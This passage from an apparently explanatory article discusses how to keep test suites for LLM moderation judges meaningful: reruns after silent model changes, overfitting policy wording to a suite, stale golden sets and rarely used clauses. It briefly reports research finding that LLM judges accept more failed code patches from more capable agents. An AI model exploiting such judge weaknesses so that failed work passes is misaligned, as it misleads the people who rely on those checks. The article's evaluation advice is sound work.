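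AWS's tests are closer to ordinary software tests. Each one stores a question, an answer and an expected result, and it passes if the actual result matches the expected one (AWS, *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*). The system returns "ambiguous" if its confidence falls below a threshold. A moderation judge could do the same for posts near the boundary of a new clause.

The suite also has to run when nobody has amended anything, because a provider can change a hosted model without telling its customers. Bashmatica makes the same point about any component that changes without a code release. Pinterest regularly reruns the same model and prompt on the version of the golden set it used to set its baseline. Because neither the model nor the prompt has changed, a large difference in the results points to a technical fault or a change in something the system depends on.

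### Policy text tuned to the suite

A team that keeps editing a clause until the suite passes will eventually get a pass, whether or not the clause has improved. If 20 wordings each have a true failure rate of 5 percent per case and their failures are independent, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one wording passes every case in a 60-case suite.

AWS's official guidance, *Address failed Automated Reasoning policy tests*, tells customers to change the conditions of a failed test, rerun it, and apply the successful change to the policy. This is a reasonable way to repair a rule that was written incorrectly, but a test used to repair the rule can no longer serve as evidence that the policy works. Teams usually solve this by splitting the suite. They edit the policy using one half and run the second half only when they are ready to release. If the second half fails and they use its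 cases to revise the clause, they need fresh cases for the next attempt.

Worked examples cause the same problem to a lesser extent. OpenAI's guide recommends including four to six short examples of cases near the decision boundary in the policy prompt. The best examples are often already in the suite, and a judge that has the answer in its prompt will get that case right.

The policy text given to the judge may also differ from the policy that users read. The guide says that early tests suggest 400 to 600 tokens is the best length (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and it advises condensing longer policies. A policy as long as Meta's would have to be shortened a great deal. A suite tests only the condensed text, so a team could amend the public policy, forget to update the prompt, and still see every old case pass. Required flips written from the public text would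 reveal the omission.

### Suites that age

Once the forum allows quoted slurs, some users will write "a man called me this" in front of a slur that nobody said to them. No post from before March 1 uses this trick, because there was no reason to, so a judge could pass the whole suite and still allow all the posts that use it.

Li argues that a fixed set of labelled outputs can show whether the judge has changed, but not whether it is still accurate on new material. In his data, judges accepted more failed code patches from more capable agents, even after he controlled for the task. A follow-up with eight other agent configurations found the same pattern, though on the same 250 coding problems. Correcting the judge with error rates measured on the previous version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li recommends having people, or a reliable test, check a sample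 of current outputs from both versions at each release.

Pinterest also checks for ageing by scoring the judge separately on the newest items in each golden set release and investigating any large drop. It chooses those items with a model that estimates how likely each candidate is to resemble what the set already contains, and experts label the least likely ones first. Pinterest then measures what share of 256 clusters of visually similar content the golden set covers. This finds new kinds of picture, but a set could cover all 256 clusters and still have no case for a particular clause, so the forum should also count its cases by clause tag. The forum can add posts from successful appeals and known incidents, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends.

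### Clauses too rare to test

A large policy has too many clauses for anyone to test each one well. OpenAI's suite for the Model Spec, which Guo and Wolfe describe, has fewer than three prompts per clause on average. It can show how well a model follows the document as a whole, but a model that passes all three prompts for one clause could still have a failure rate as high as 63 percent on that clause. Amending a single clause would barely change the overall score.

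The forum has the same difficulty with rules that rarely apply. If one post in 100,000 depends on a clause, moderators would have to read about six million random posts to find 60. They can instead search for likely examples or write their own, and both are worth doing. Invented cases test whether the judge applies the clause as its author intended, but real posts are usually stranger than any a policy team invents.

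For such a clause, the forum can have people review every verdict in which the judge cites it and a sample of posts that a search suggests the judge missed. The forum then adds each reviewed post to the golden set. At 15 posts a year, it will take four years to collect its 60 cases, and by then it may well have amended the clause again.
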